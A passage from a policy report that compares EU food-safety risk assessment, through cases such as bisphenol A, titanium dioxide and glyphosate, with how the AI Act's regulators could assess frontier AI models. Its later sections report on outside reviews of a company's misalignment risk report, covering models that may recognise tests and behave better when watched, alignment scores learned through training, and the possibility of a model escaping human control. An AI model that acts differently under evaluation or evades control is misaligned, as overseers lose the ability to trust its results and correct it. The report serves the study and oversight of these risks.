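The EU has rarely used the rule. In its 2018 evaluation of food law, the European Commission counted only one food emergency in which the EU relied on it. In that case, during a 2011 E. coli outbreak in Germany, the EU stopped imports of seeds and beans from Egypt before anyone knew the exact source of the contamination. It reviewed the ban within three and a half months and extended it by five months. Some other provisional measures have lasted much longer. The EU's rules on pesticide residues in baby food,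 for example, had been provisional since 1999.

National governments apply the precautionary principle more loosely. They gave the evaluators 23 examples of measures, but cited persisting scientific uncertainty, one of the two legal conditions, for only three of them. About a third of the measures had lasted more than five years, and governments had reviewed only about half.

Food law is more cautious than the few uses of Article 7 suggest. Companies must show that additives and many other products are safe before selling them, so authorities can refuse a doubtful product without invoking the precautionary principle.

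### Bisphenol A: a limit 20,000 times lower

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard plastics and the coatings inside food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. The EU banned it in babies' feeding bottles in 2011 as a precaution. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. The Commission asked for a new assessment in 2016, and in April 2023 EFSA cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, one 20,000th of the earlier figure.

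EFSA based the new limit on a study of mice. The offspring of mothers given bisphenol A during pregnancy and nursing had a larger share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. These mice were not ill. But other research links Th17 cells to inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma, and EFSA concluded from the evidence as a whole that the increase counted as harmful.

The European Medicines Agency did not accept this. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) agreed that the cells had increased but wanted direct evidence that the increase leads to disease. The two agencies had met in November 2022 to look for common ground but could not agree on a limit. They attributed this to their different purposes, methods and definitions of harm.

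Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR, had more specific objections. The mice lived in cages made of polycarbonate, a plastic that contains bisphenol A, so nobody knows what dose they received. EFSA converted mouse doses into human ones using blood measurements from only one or two animals over a single hour. BfR thinks this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. BfR's own limit is 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's but still 20 times lower than the one from 2015.

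EFSA found that people's intake, which it had estimated in 2015, was 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, and concluded that the whole population faced a health concern. That intake is roughly 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram a day, which is at or below BfR's limit. The agencies disagreed partly about how much evidence is enough, which is a value judgement as well as a scientific one.

The Commission followed EFSA. In July 2024, the member states approved a ban on bisphenol A in food packaging and other materials that touch food, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025), and the Commission adopted it that December. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), which sets out the ban, explains that a stricter limit on how much may leak into food would not work because laboratories cannot reliably measure amounts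 as small as EFSA's figure would require.

*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a scientific article, had predicted that the new limit "would essentially ban" the chemical in food packaging. EFSA could not ban anything, but its choice of limit left the risk managers little to decide about the substance itself, so they mostly decided on exceptions and timing. They exempted filters that remove germs from food, because no substitute works at commercial scale, and the linings of large tanks, because replacing them would cost too much. Most products got 18 months to comply, and some food cans got until July 2028.

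In this case, much of the caution came from the assessors, and the managers reduced it. This is roughly the reverse of what Article 7 describes.

### Titanium dioxide in food

Titanium dioxide (E171) is a white pigment added to foods such as pastries, sauces and soups. In 2016 EFSA found no cause for concern but asked for more tests. France's food safety agency, ANSES, reviewed the pigment in 2019. EFSA replied that ANSES had only repeated known uncertainties and found nothing to overturn the 2016 conclusion. France banned the pigment in food anyway in 2020, according to Food Safety Magazine.

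In March 2020 the Commission asked EFSA to reassess the additive using new data and new guidance on very small particles. In May 2021 EFSA announced in *Titanium dioxide* that it no longer considered the additive safe, because its experts could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. They had not shown that the particles do so in people who eat them, and the evidence of other toxic effects was inconclusive.

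Officials from the Commission and the member states met just 12 days later and agreed to remove the additive from food, according to the Irish food safety authority's page *EFSA Opinion Titanium dioxide (E171)*. The member states endorsed the ban unanimously in September, and the Commission adopted it in January 2022.

The UK's Food Standards Agency reviewed the evidence, found no safety concern and kept the additive legal. The EU decided differently because its rules treat doubt about an additive's safety as a reason not to allow it, though critics can cite the disagreement as evidence that the EU is too cautious. An assessor who must establish that a product is safe needs much less evidence to object than one who must establish that it is dangerous.

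The same doubt led to a different decision about medicines. Titanium dioxide colours and coats many pills, and the medicines agency warned that requiring companies to replace it would almost certainly cause shortages. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022) therefore banned the pigment in food but provisionally kept it in medicines. Here the separation worked as intended, since EFSA described the risk and the Commission weighed it against the risk of patients going without their pills.

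Waiting for EFSA may have harmed people in the rest of the EU, who ate the pigment for about two years longer than people in France. But if the pigment is harmless, France gained nothing by banning it early, and EFSA's finding does not settle whether it is harmful.

### Titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen

A second case about titanium dioxide, which concerned inhaling the powder rather than eating it, went badly for the EU. In 2016 ANSES proposed that the EU classify the substance as a presumed carcinogen by inhalation. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) supported a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen, in 2017, and the Commission adopted that classification for certain powders in 2019. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

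The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), RAC had not taken into account all the relevant factors in assessing a key study. One issue was what density to assume for the particles, which clump together. The Court of Justice also thought the General Court had gone too far by answering that scientific question itself instead of only checking how RAC had approached it.

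The case was close. In February 2025, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*. The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, called the result a victory for industrial lobby groups and a setback for public health. Industry won because the judges found that the committee had not done its assessment properly, though they did not find the powder harmless.

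Nine years after the French proposal, the EU had no valid classification, and the Commission had lost in court because of a mistake in another body's work. A separate opinion gives a company's lawyers one more document to attack, but it also gives judges something definite to check. If the Commission had assessed the powder itself and made the same mistake, it would presumably still have lost, though its reasoning might have been harder to find.

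### Neonicotinoids, and what happens when governments deadlock

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that can harm bees. In early 2013, after an opinion from EFSA on the risks to bees, the Commission proposed restricting three of them. On 15 March, 13 member states voted for the proposal, 9 voted against and 5 abstained, so neither side had a qualified majority (EuropaWire, 2013). The appeal committee also deadlocked on 29 April, with 15 for, 8 against and 4 abstentions, as Scientific American reported. The rules then let the Commission adopt the restrictions alone, and they applied from December.

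The deadlock delayed the neonicotinoid restrictions by about six weeks but did not weaken them in court. The Court of Justice upheld them in May 2021 on the basis of the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*.

When EFSA finds a genetically modified crop safe and the Commission proposes to authorise it, some governments vote against it or abstain, often for reasons other than safety. Abstaining lets them avoid both angering voters at home and contradicting the scientists. The vote often ends without a qualified majority for or against, and the Commission then usually authorises the crop.

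When governments deadlock, the Commission decides, and it usually follows EFSA. That is why the insecticides were restricted and the crops went on sale. Deadlock therefore makes the system neither more nor less cautious. A government that wants a different result has to persuade enough others to vote with it, since abstaining is not enough to block the Commission.

Governments could also soften the restrictions on insecticides by granting emergency authorisations. In 2018 the EU extended the restrictions to a ban on all outdoor use, and in January 2020 it did not renew the approval of a fourth neonicotinoid. But pesticide law lets a member state temporarily allow a banned product if crops face a serious danger and there is no other solution. According to EFSA's *Neonicotinoids*, 11 countries granted 17 emergency authorisations for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. Agence Europe's *Bee-killing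 neonicotinoids* reported that EFSA later reviewed all 17 and found them justified.

Campaigners saw the exemptions as a loophole. PAN Europe (2023), a network that opposes pesticides, complained that their number rose significantly after the 2018 ban. Radio Free's *Good news for bees as top EU court closes pesticide loophole* (2023) reports 236 exemptions for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. A problem that returns every spring does not seem to be an emergency in the ordinary sense, although a farmer with no other way to protect beet may disagree. Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen note in *What is an emergency?* (2022) that the definition can be controversial and highly consequential.

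In January 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot grant an exemption for treated seeds that the Commission has expressly prohibited, according to the Conseil d'État's *Neonicotinoids*. The ruling came almost ten years after the first restrictions. EFSA's opinions had helped get the insecticides banned, but they could not stop governments from making exceptions. This weakness matters less for AI models, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on their providers.

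### Too cautious and too slow

The Commission followed the scientific agency in all of these cases, which fits its 2018 statement that it had very rarely departed from EFSA's opinions. But frequent agreement would not show that the opinions made decisions more cautious. The Commission writes many of the questions EFSA answers, and it also agrees with EFSA when EFSA finds a product safe, as with glyphosate and many genetically modified crops.

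The time each case took is easier to compare.

| Case | From request or proposal to opinion | From opinion to EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A in food packaging | About 7 years | 20 months |
| Titanium dioxide in food | 14 months | 8 months |
| Titanium dioxide as a carcinogen | About 1 year | About 2 years, before the courts annulled it |

Neither the assessors nor the managers were consistently slower. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that, for new types of food, the committee stage after EFSA's opinion took 434 days on average, mostly because the member states were discussing what to do. A single office that handled both assessment and management would still need time for that discussion.

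The worst delay arose at the Commission and had little to do with a scientific agency. EU law required the Commission to set criteria by 2013 for identifying endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones, in pesticides. According to *Food-Borne Endocrine-Disruption* (El Gemayel, 2025), the Commission missed the deadline, saying that the science was complex and it needed to consult further, while industry lobbied hard against strict criteria. Sweden took the Commission to court in 2014 and won in 2015. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, and the first pesticide bans under them came in 2023.

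El Gemayel blames both the lobbying and the Commission's insistence on scientific certainty. Whichever mattered more, a decision-maker who wants to wait can always ask for more research, whether or not the scientists work in a separate body. Separation makes this excuse easier to use, but the Commission used it here without separation.

The system can therefore be both too cautious and too slow to protect people. EFSA, for example, took seven years to set a very low limit for bisphenol A. The effect of a delay depends on whether people are already using the product. A company can't sell a new food until it has permission, so the 434-day wait protects consumers if the food turns out to be harmful. Bisphenol A was already in cans across Europe, so people continued to be exposed to it during the assessment.

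AI models are like bisphenol A in this respect. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so if the AI Office takes longer to decide, people keep using the model in the meantime. Copying EFSA without food law's approval system would add delay but not much caution.

Separation is also unlikely to have created the caution. The Council banned four antibiotics in animal feed as a precaution in 1998, four years before EFSA existed, even though a scientific committee inside the Commission had found no immediate risk from one of them, virginiamycin. The duty on companies to show that their products are safe probably explains more of the EU's strictness about food than separation does.

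### How much time would a separate opinion take for an AI model?

None of these timetables would work for AI models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If assessors had started on Mythos Preview immediately and taken as long as EFSA took to assess titanium dioxide in food, they would finish in June 2027.

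METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026), published in November, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, it would grow about 15-fold in 14 months, to roughly 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

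| Waiting time | Example | Growth in task length if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | The AI Office's deadline for responding to a qualified alert | 9% |
| 46 days | EFSA's slowest urgent opinion between 2006 and 2013 | About a third |
| 9 months | RAC's deadline for an opinion on a restriction | Nearly 6-fold |
| 14 months | EFSA's reassessment of titanium dioxide in food | About 15-fold |

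These figures are only a rough guide to the danger, because METR's tasks are largely about software and a model that can work twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. An opinion on one model remains true of that model after a better one appears, but officials would have less use for it because criminals would also have moved to the newer model.

The AI Act's own procedures can be fast. Alerts have a two-week deadline, and the Commission can order interim measures without a scientific opinion if it finds an urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act.

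If the Commission had to get an opinion from a separate body, much of the work would take no longer than it does now. Somebody has to test the model in any case, and the tests take the same time whoever employs the testers. The extra time would go into agreeing on the question, giving the assessors access to the model, and writing and adopting the opinion.

The European Commission could shorten some of these steps in advance. Under its 2026 regulation on enforcement, it may keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint evaluators from that list without a new selection procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A separate agency could keep a similar list and agree on standard questions and terms of access before a case begins.

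EFSA's urgent opinions took 8 to 14 days on average for complex requests, but EFSA could usually draw on existing studies. Assessors of a new AI model may have to design the tests first. A new agency would also probably be slow in its first years. If the tests were ready, an extra two to six weeks seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary case. If they were not, the opinion could take months, although an AI Office that had to design the same tests would not be much faster.

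Scientists could have spent a few weeks writing an opinion on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents without delaying the Commission's first big case. The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026 and was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December. If it later sends a company preliminary findings, the company will have at least 21 days to respond. An opinion delivered after the findings would probably lengthen that period, but an earlier one would not.

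In an emergency, even two weeks could be too long. If a provider is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, a later ban cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded, whereas keeping the model off the market for two weeks by mistake would cost the provider some sales. The EU faced a similar choice with Egyptian seeds in 2011 and banned them first, then reviewed the ban. If the Commission could likewise order interim measures against an AI model before asking for the opinion, the opinion would not delay the first response and would affect only how long the measures stayed in force.

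## Who carries out the assessments, and can that work be outsourced?

Separate risk assessment agencies do little testing themselves. When a company wants to sell a pesticide in the EU, it pays laboratories to run the safety studies. A national authority, called the rapporteur, drafts an assessment from those studies and from published research. Experts from the other member states review the draft, and EFSA publishes a conclusion.

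EFSA also outsources some of its work. Under Article 36 of the General Food Law, its management board keeps a list of institutes and universities that member states have nominated. EFSA can pay these organisations to collect data, search the literature or prepare part of an opinion, which an EFSA panel then has to adopt as its own.

Making companies pay for the studies is reasonable, since long animal experiments are expensive and the company will keep the profits. But it lets companies choose what regulators see. Suppose a pesticide is harmful and a well-run study would detect the harm 70% of the time. If the company runs one study and submits it, regulators get a falsely reassuring result 30% of the time. If it runs three and submits only the most reassuring one, that rises to 66% without anyone falsifying anything.

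ECHA depends on companies even more. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with a dossier on its properties, and no national authority drafts an assessment first. ECHA checks that every dossier is complete but examines the content of only some. The law originally required it to examine at least 5%, and the Commission raised that minimum to 20% in 2020.

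In 2018, about three-quarters of the dossiers that ECHA checked lacked important safety information. ECHA picks dossiers it has doubts about, so the rate for all dossiers is probably lower. A broader screening by German authorities found a rate of about a third for substances sold in large volumes, which is still high for a system in which most dossiers get no thorough check.

### Glyphosate

The best-known dispute over outsourced assessment concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto introduced as Roundup in the 1970s. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

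The two bodies had used different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies and also considered the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also had the companies' unpublished studies. EFSA's statement about cancer was about the hazard, as IARC's was, so the common explanation that IARC assesses only hazards while EFSA assesses risks explains less than it seems to.

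Outsiders could not check how much the unpublished studies had mattered, because EFSA refused to release parts of them until the EU's General Court annulled its refusals in March 2019.

By then the German draft that EFSA's conclusion drew on was also in dispute. Germany had been the rapporteur, and its risk assessment institute, BfR, had written the part on health. Several members of the European Parliament commissioned a check from Stefan Weber, who specialises in detecting plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the campaign group Global 2000. They used software to compare BfR's draft with the companies' application, and classed 50.1% of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarised. BfR had also copied the companies' explanation of how they evaluated the literature and presented it as its own approach.

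BfR rejected the accusation, saying that authorities in these procedures normally reuse passages from an application once they have checked them and agree with them.

That defence is fair for a description of how a laboratory fed its rats. It is much weaker for the chapters Weber and Burtscher-Schaden examined, where the companies judged independent research, including some that suggested their product was dangerous. Readers of the draft could not tell which judgements BfR had reached itself and which it had only accepted.

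The copying does not show that the conclusion was wrong. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. But the committee drew on many of the same company studies, so its agreement is only a partial check on them.

Meanwhile campaigners had organised a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign it. According to Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson (2020), in *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*, it had 1,070,865 signatures when the Commission received it in October 2017. It called for a ban on glyphosate and for approvals to rest only on published studies commissioned by public authorities rather than companies. In December the Commission declined to propose a ban and renewed glyphosate's approval for five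 years. It kept the rule that companies pay for studies but promised to make the studies public.

For the next renewal, the EU replaced the single rapporteur with a group of four countries: France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, though it listed gaps in the data. The member states twice failed to reach a qualified majority, and the Commission then renewed the approval on its own until December 2033.

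The argument about the evidence has continued. In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna published a long-term study that reported more tumours in rats given glyphosate, at doses that included the EU's acceptable daily intake. Later that year a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. Internal Monsanto emails released in American lawsuits had suggested that the company's employees helped write the review without being named as authors. Requiring published studies would not have solved this problem, because the review was itself published.

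### The 2019 transparency law

The Commission proposed its reform in April 2018, and it became Regulation 2019/1381. The law changes what happens at each stage of an application.

Before a study starts, the company must notify EFSA of its title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so that EFSA can compare the two notifications. An application that relies on a study EFSA was not notified of, or omits one it was notified of, is invalid unless the company has a valid justification. If the company corrects the application and applies again, it has to wait six months. In the example of the three studies, EFSA would know that two were missing.

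For renewals, EFSA also consults the public on the studies a company is planning, so other scientists can object to a poor design before anyone has spent money on it. Once EFSA has accepted an application, it publishes the supporting data, apart from details whose disclosure would seriously harm the company's commercial interests, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant evidence. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission an EU-funded study to verify the evidence.

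The law has a gap outside the EU, where laboratories have to notify only if an international agreement requires it. It also leaves companies to choose and pay the laboratories.

There is little evidence yet of what the law has achieved. A dispute over glyphosate prompted it, but it applies only to applications made since March 2021, and the companies had applied to renew glyphosate's approval in 2020. Progress towards the law's main aim is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many unfavourable studies companies would have withheld without it.

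Chatzopoulou and colleagues expected the law to disappoint. They thought EFSA should have copied more from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where scientists from the member states take part in the assessment itself. At EFSA, governments as a group first get involved when they vote on the decision. For certain procedures the EMA also appoints a co-rapporteur, who prepares a second assessment independently of the first. The comparison is not entirely fair to EFSA, because people accept genetic engineering much more readily in medicines than in food, whoever assesses it. But a second assessor would have been useful for glyphosate. It would have been easy to notice if two authorities had both copied the application, and an assessment by one that hadn't would have shown what an independent reading looked like.

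### Who tests AI models?

For AI models, too, the company does most of the risk assessment. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Under the code of practice, they send the AI Office a report on each model before release, covering the risks they found, their tests and their safeguards. The AI Office reads this report much as a rapporteur reads a pesticide dossier, and could be just as tempted to copy the company's wording.

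The code adds external evaluators, whom the provider chooses. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, providers that sign the code must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven to be about as safe as a comparable one or the provider cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can test the most capable models, and a provider that offers evaluators little time or poor access is more likely to find none.

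Evaluators are supposed to get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code does not specify how much access is adequate in a given case. In practice, external evaluators have usually had limited access and little time.

Other researchers can test a model after its release, though by then people are already using it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions and publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and behave responsibly, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days. This is an advantage over the EFSA system, whose critics had to go to court to get the glyphosate studies.

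The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal ones but not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. This claim serves its members' interests, but it is largely true. Food law is based on the same assumption: companies carry out the basic studies, and authorities concentrate on checking them.

The AI Office had still not decided which evaluators count as independent shortly before enforcement began. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, it asked for experts to help develop independence and qualification requirements for the evaluators that providers engage. The workshop was planned for 15 July, less than three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By then, the code had been in place for about a year.

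### The AI Office's contractors

Like EFSA, the AI Office pays outside organisations for assessment work. Its tender for technical help with AI safety was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four of the six lots cover the risks named in the code of practice, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks. The sixth pays for software and infrastructure to test models that act as agents.

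At least two of the six contracts run for about three years. If they all do, they average roughly €500,000 per lot per year, enough to pay for a handful of specialists. That is modest for testing the products of companies as large as OpenAI and Google.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling, as well as three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation, where it will try to get models to misbehave. The contract for sociotechnical risks went to a team led by the consultancy Technopolis, whose members include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's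 *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the firm had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice.

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors do much more than run tests. They hold workshops with the AI Office, produce risk models, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds", and write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing risks. Setting a threshold for dangerous capability involves judging whether it is worse to flag a safe model or miss a dangerous one, and officials should make that judgement. The AI Office can do so because it takes part in the workshops, but it will need staff who understand the risk models well enough to disagree with the contractors who built them. Otherwise, it will end up approving a contractor's value judgement as though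 it were a measurement.

The notice also calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping a test private makes it harder for a provider to train a model to pass it, but also prevents outside scientists from finding its mistakes. A provider that fails the test will also want to see it. The Commission will probably have to show the test to somebody, most obviously the scientific panel.

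### Experts appointed under Article 92

To evaluate a particular model, the Commission can appoint independent experts from the scientific panel or a standing list. It can also hire them through public procurement, which would suit an organisation with its own laboratory and engineers.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation on enforcement lists what the Commission must consider when judging whether an expert is independent. The list includes any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It also includes contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves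 that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

The word "consider" gives the Commission a lot of discretion. EFSA's two-year wait excludes an expert automatically, whereas a contract from last month counts against an AI evaluator but doesn't automatically exclude it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators, and SecureBio also helps the AI Office develop tests for biological risks. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an Anthropic model under Article 92, it would have to weigh SecureBio's work for Anthropic.

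An evaluator that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, as a pesticide laboratory does, though there is no sign that SecureBio has done anything improper. A strict ban on such evaluators could leave the Commission with nobody to appoint, and people who have tested a company's earlier models may be the best at testing its next one. The Commission could reasonably let these organisations build tests and have somebody else run them on their clients' models.

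### What METR found out about Anthropic's models

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. These reviews give a good idea of what an outside assessor can establish, though they were not part of EU enforcement.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage in many cases. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and behave better when they do.

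Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

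The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mostly for a different reason. They attributed the low risk to the limits of what the models could do rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

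An outside reader can learn a good deal about a safety assessment without running any tests. Jurkovic and colleagues could tell whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and which arguments those conclusions depended on. The reason a model is judged safe matters to a regulator, because a model that is safe only because it lacks ability gives no assurance about a more capable successor.

The reviewers could not establish whether the internal document was complete. If Anthropic had left a test with worrying results out of both versions, a review based on the document alone would not have found it. EFSA had the same problem with pesticide studies before 2021.

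More access helps with this. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company shared extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. The review covered the risk that AI speeds up research and development, including AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

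Access was probably not the only reason METR could challenge Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, had already concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, even though METR had only some additional non-public material for that review.

The November terms were also better for METR. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing parts mattered to the findings. An expert working under Article 92 would be in a stronger position, with a legal right to access instead of relying on the company's agreement. The expert's report would go to the Commission, and the company could not veto it.

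Even with full access, assessors have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a profit is, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for loss of control. METR's conclusions were therefore partly expert judgement, and METR itself called one of them a best guess.

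### Which food-law safeguards would transfer?

| Safeguard in food law | Closest equivalent for AI models | Would it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies notify studies before they start | Providers tell the AI Office at what points they will run lighter evaluations | Yes, for the tests a provider relies on |
| EFSA publishes the companies' data | Providers publish summaries where needed to reduce risks | Partly |
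| EFSA can commission a study to verify disputed evidence | The AI Office can test the model or appoint experts | The AI Office's power is already broader |
| Laboratories follow common standards, and inspectors check them | The AI Office is developing requirements for evaluators | Only once there are standards for the tests |

Notification would need adapting for AI. Pesticide companies start a few large studies, while AI developers run automated tests constantly, so a register of every test would be useless. The AI Office could ask for advance notice only of the main evaluations that will support a model's release, including any done by outsiders. The provider would then have to report every result or explain why any are missing. It would also have to say how many versions of the model it tested, because a provider that tests ten versions and reports only the best has the same advantage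 as a pesticide company that runs three rat studies and submits only the most favourable.

Publication transfers less well to AI. Unlike a rat study, an AI test can lose its value once its questions are public and end up in training data. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would also be dangerous to publish. The AI Office could publish the methods and overall results, and let the scientific panel see the rest. Cotra's argument for openness is strong here, because researchers cannot develop better standards if they see only the conclusions.

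The largest gap is the lack of standards. Regulators have required laboratories to follow rules called good laboratory practice since the late 1970s, after an American laboratory was caught faking safety studies on a large scale. The rules cover matters such as record-keeping, and inspectors can check a laboratory's raw data against its report. Internationally agreed guidelines also describe how to run the common toxicity tests. An assessor can therefore rely to some extent on a rat study from an unfamiliar laboratory without repeating it.

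*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, found nothing comparable for general-purpose AI models. Rewording a test's questions or repeating the same test could change a model's score substantially. Some tests also measured the wrong thing. When Meta tested whether its openly available model Llama 3 would refuse harmful requests, it did not consider that users could cheaply remove the safeguards.

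Paskov and colleagues proposed that a group of vetted independent researchers, perhaps within the scientific panel, write standards and keep revising them. They wanted evaluators to document their methods, use large enough samples, try hard to bring out a model's abilities and let others repeat the work. They also warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. Requirements for keeping records should stay useful longer than requirements for particular tests, and alone would let an official see how many times an evaluator ran a test before getting the reported result.

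Assessors working for the AI Office can apply two of the lessons from glyphosate without new science. Those drafting an assessment can mark every passage that comes from the provider, and for the most disputed models, a second team can write its own assessment before reading the first.

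## Did separation win public trust?

After the BSE crisis, the EU needed people to believe official statements about food again. EFSA has since used Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion polling programme, to ask Europeans whom they trust on food risks. Most now trust EU institutions, but that trust barely changed between 2010 and 2019 and rose only afterwards, more than 16 years after EFSA started work.

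### Four surveys

Each survey covered every member state, mostly through face-to-face interviews. The table shows how many people trusted each source of information on food risks, either totally or to some extent.

| | 2010 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 26,691 | 27,655 | 26,509 | 26,370 |
| Scientists | 73% | 82% | 82% public, 63% private | 84% public, 66% private |
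| EU institutions | 57% | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| National level | 47% (governments) | 60% (authorities) | 66% (authorities) | 70% (authorities) |
| Food safety agencies | 64% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The 2010 percentages come from Eurobarometer's *Food-related risks* (2010), and the sample size comes from EFSA's *2010 Eurobarometer survey report on risk perception in the EU* (2010). The 2019 figures come from EFSA's *Europeans on today’s food issues* (2019), except the sample size, which comes from EFSA's *2019 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2019). The later figures come from Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022 and 2025).

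The 2010 survey has the best evidence for separation. Trust in food safety agencies was 7 points higher than in EU institutions and 17 points higher than in national governments. But the question covered national and European agencies together, and some national agencies also make decisions. Later surveys dropped the question, so they don't show how trust in EFSA itself has changed.

The latest increase was also limited to partial trust. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who trusted EU institutions rose by 3 points, but the share who trusted them totally fell from 15% to 13%.

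### Do people know that EFSA exists?

People can only trust EFSA for being separate if they know that it is. In 2019, 28% of Europeans knew that the EU relies on scientists for expert advice on food risks, and EFSA concluded that Europeans had a fairly limited understanding of the system. The figure rose to 70% in 2022 and 76% in 2025. In 2025, 68% also agreed that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice on food safety, up from 61% in 2022. EFSA's executive director called the 2025 results "hugely encouraging" in EFSA's *More and more Europeans know how EU food safety works* (2025).

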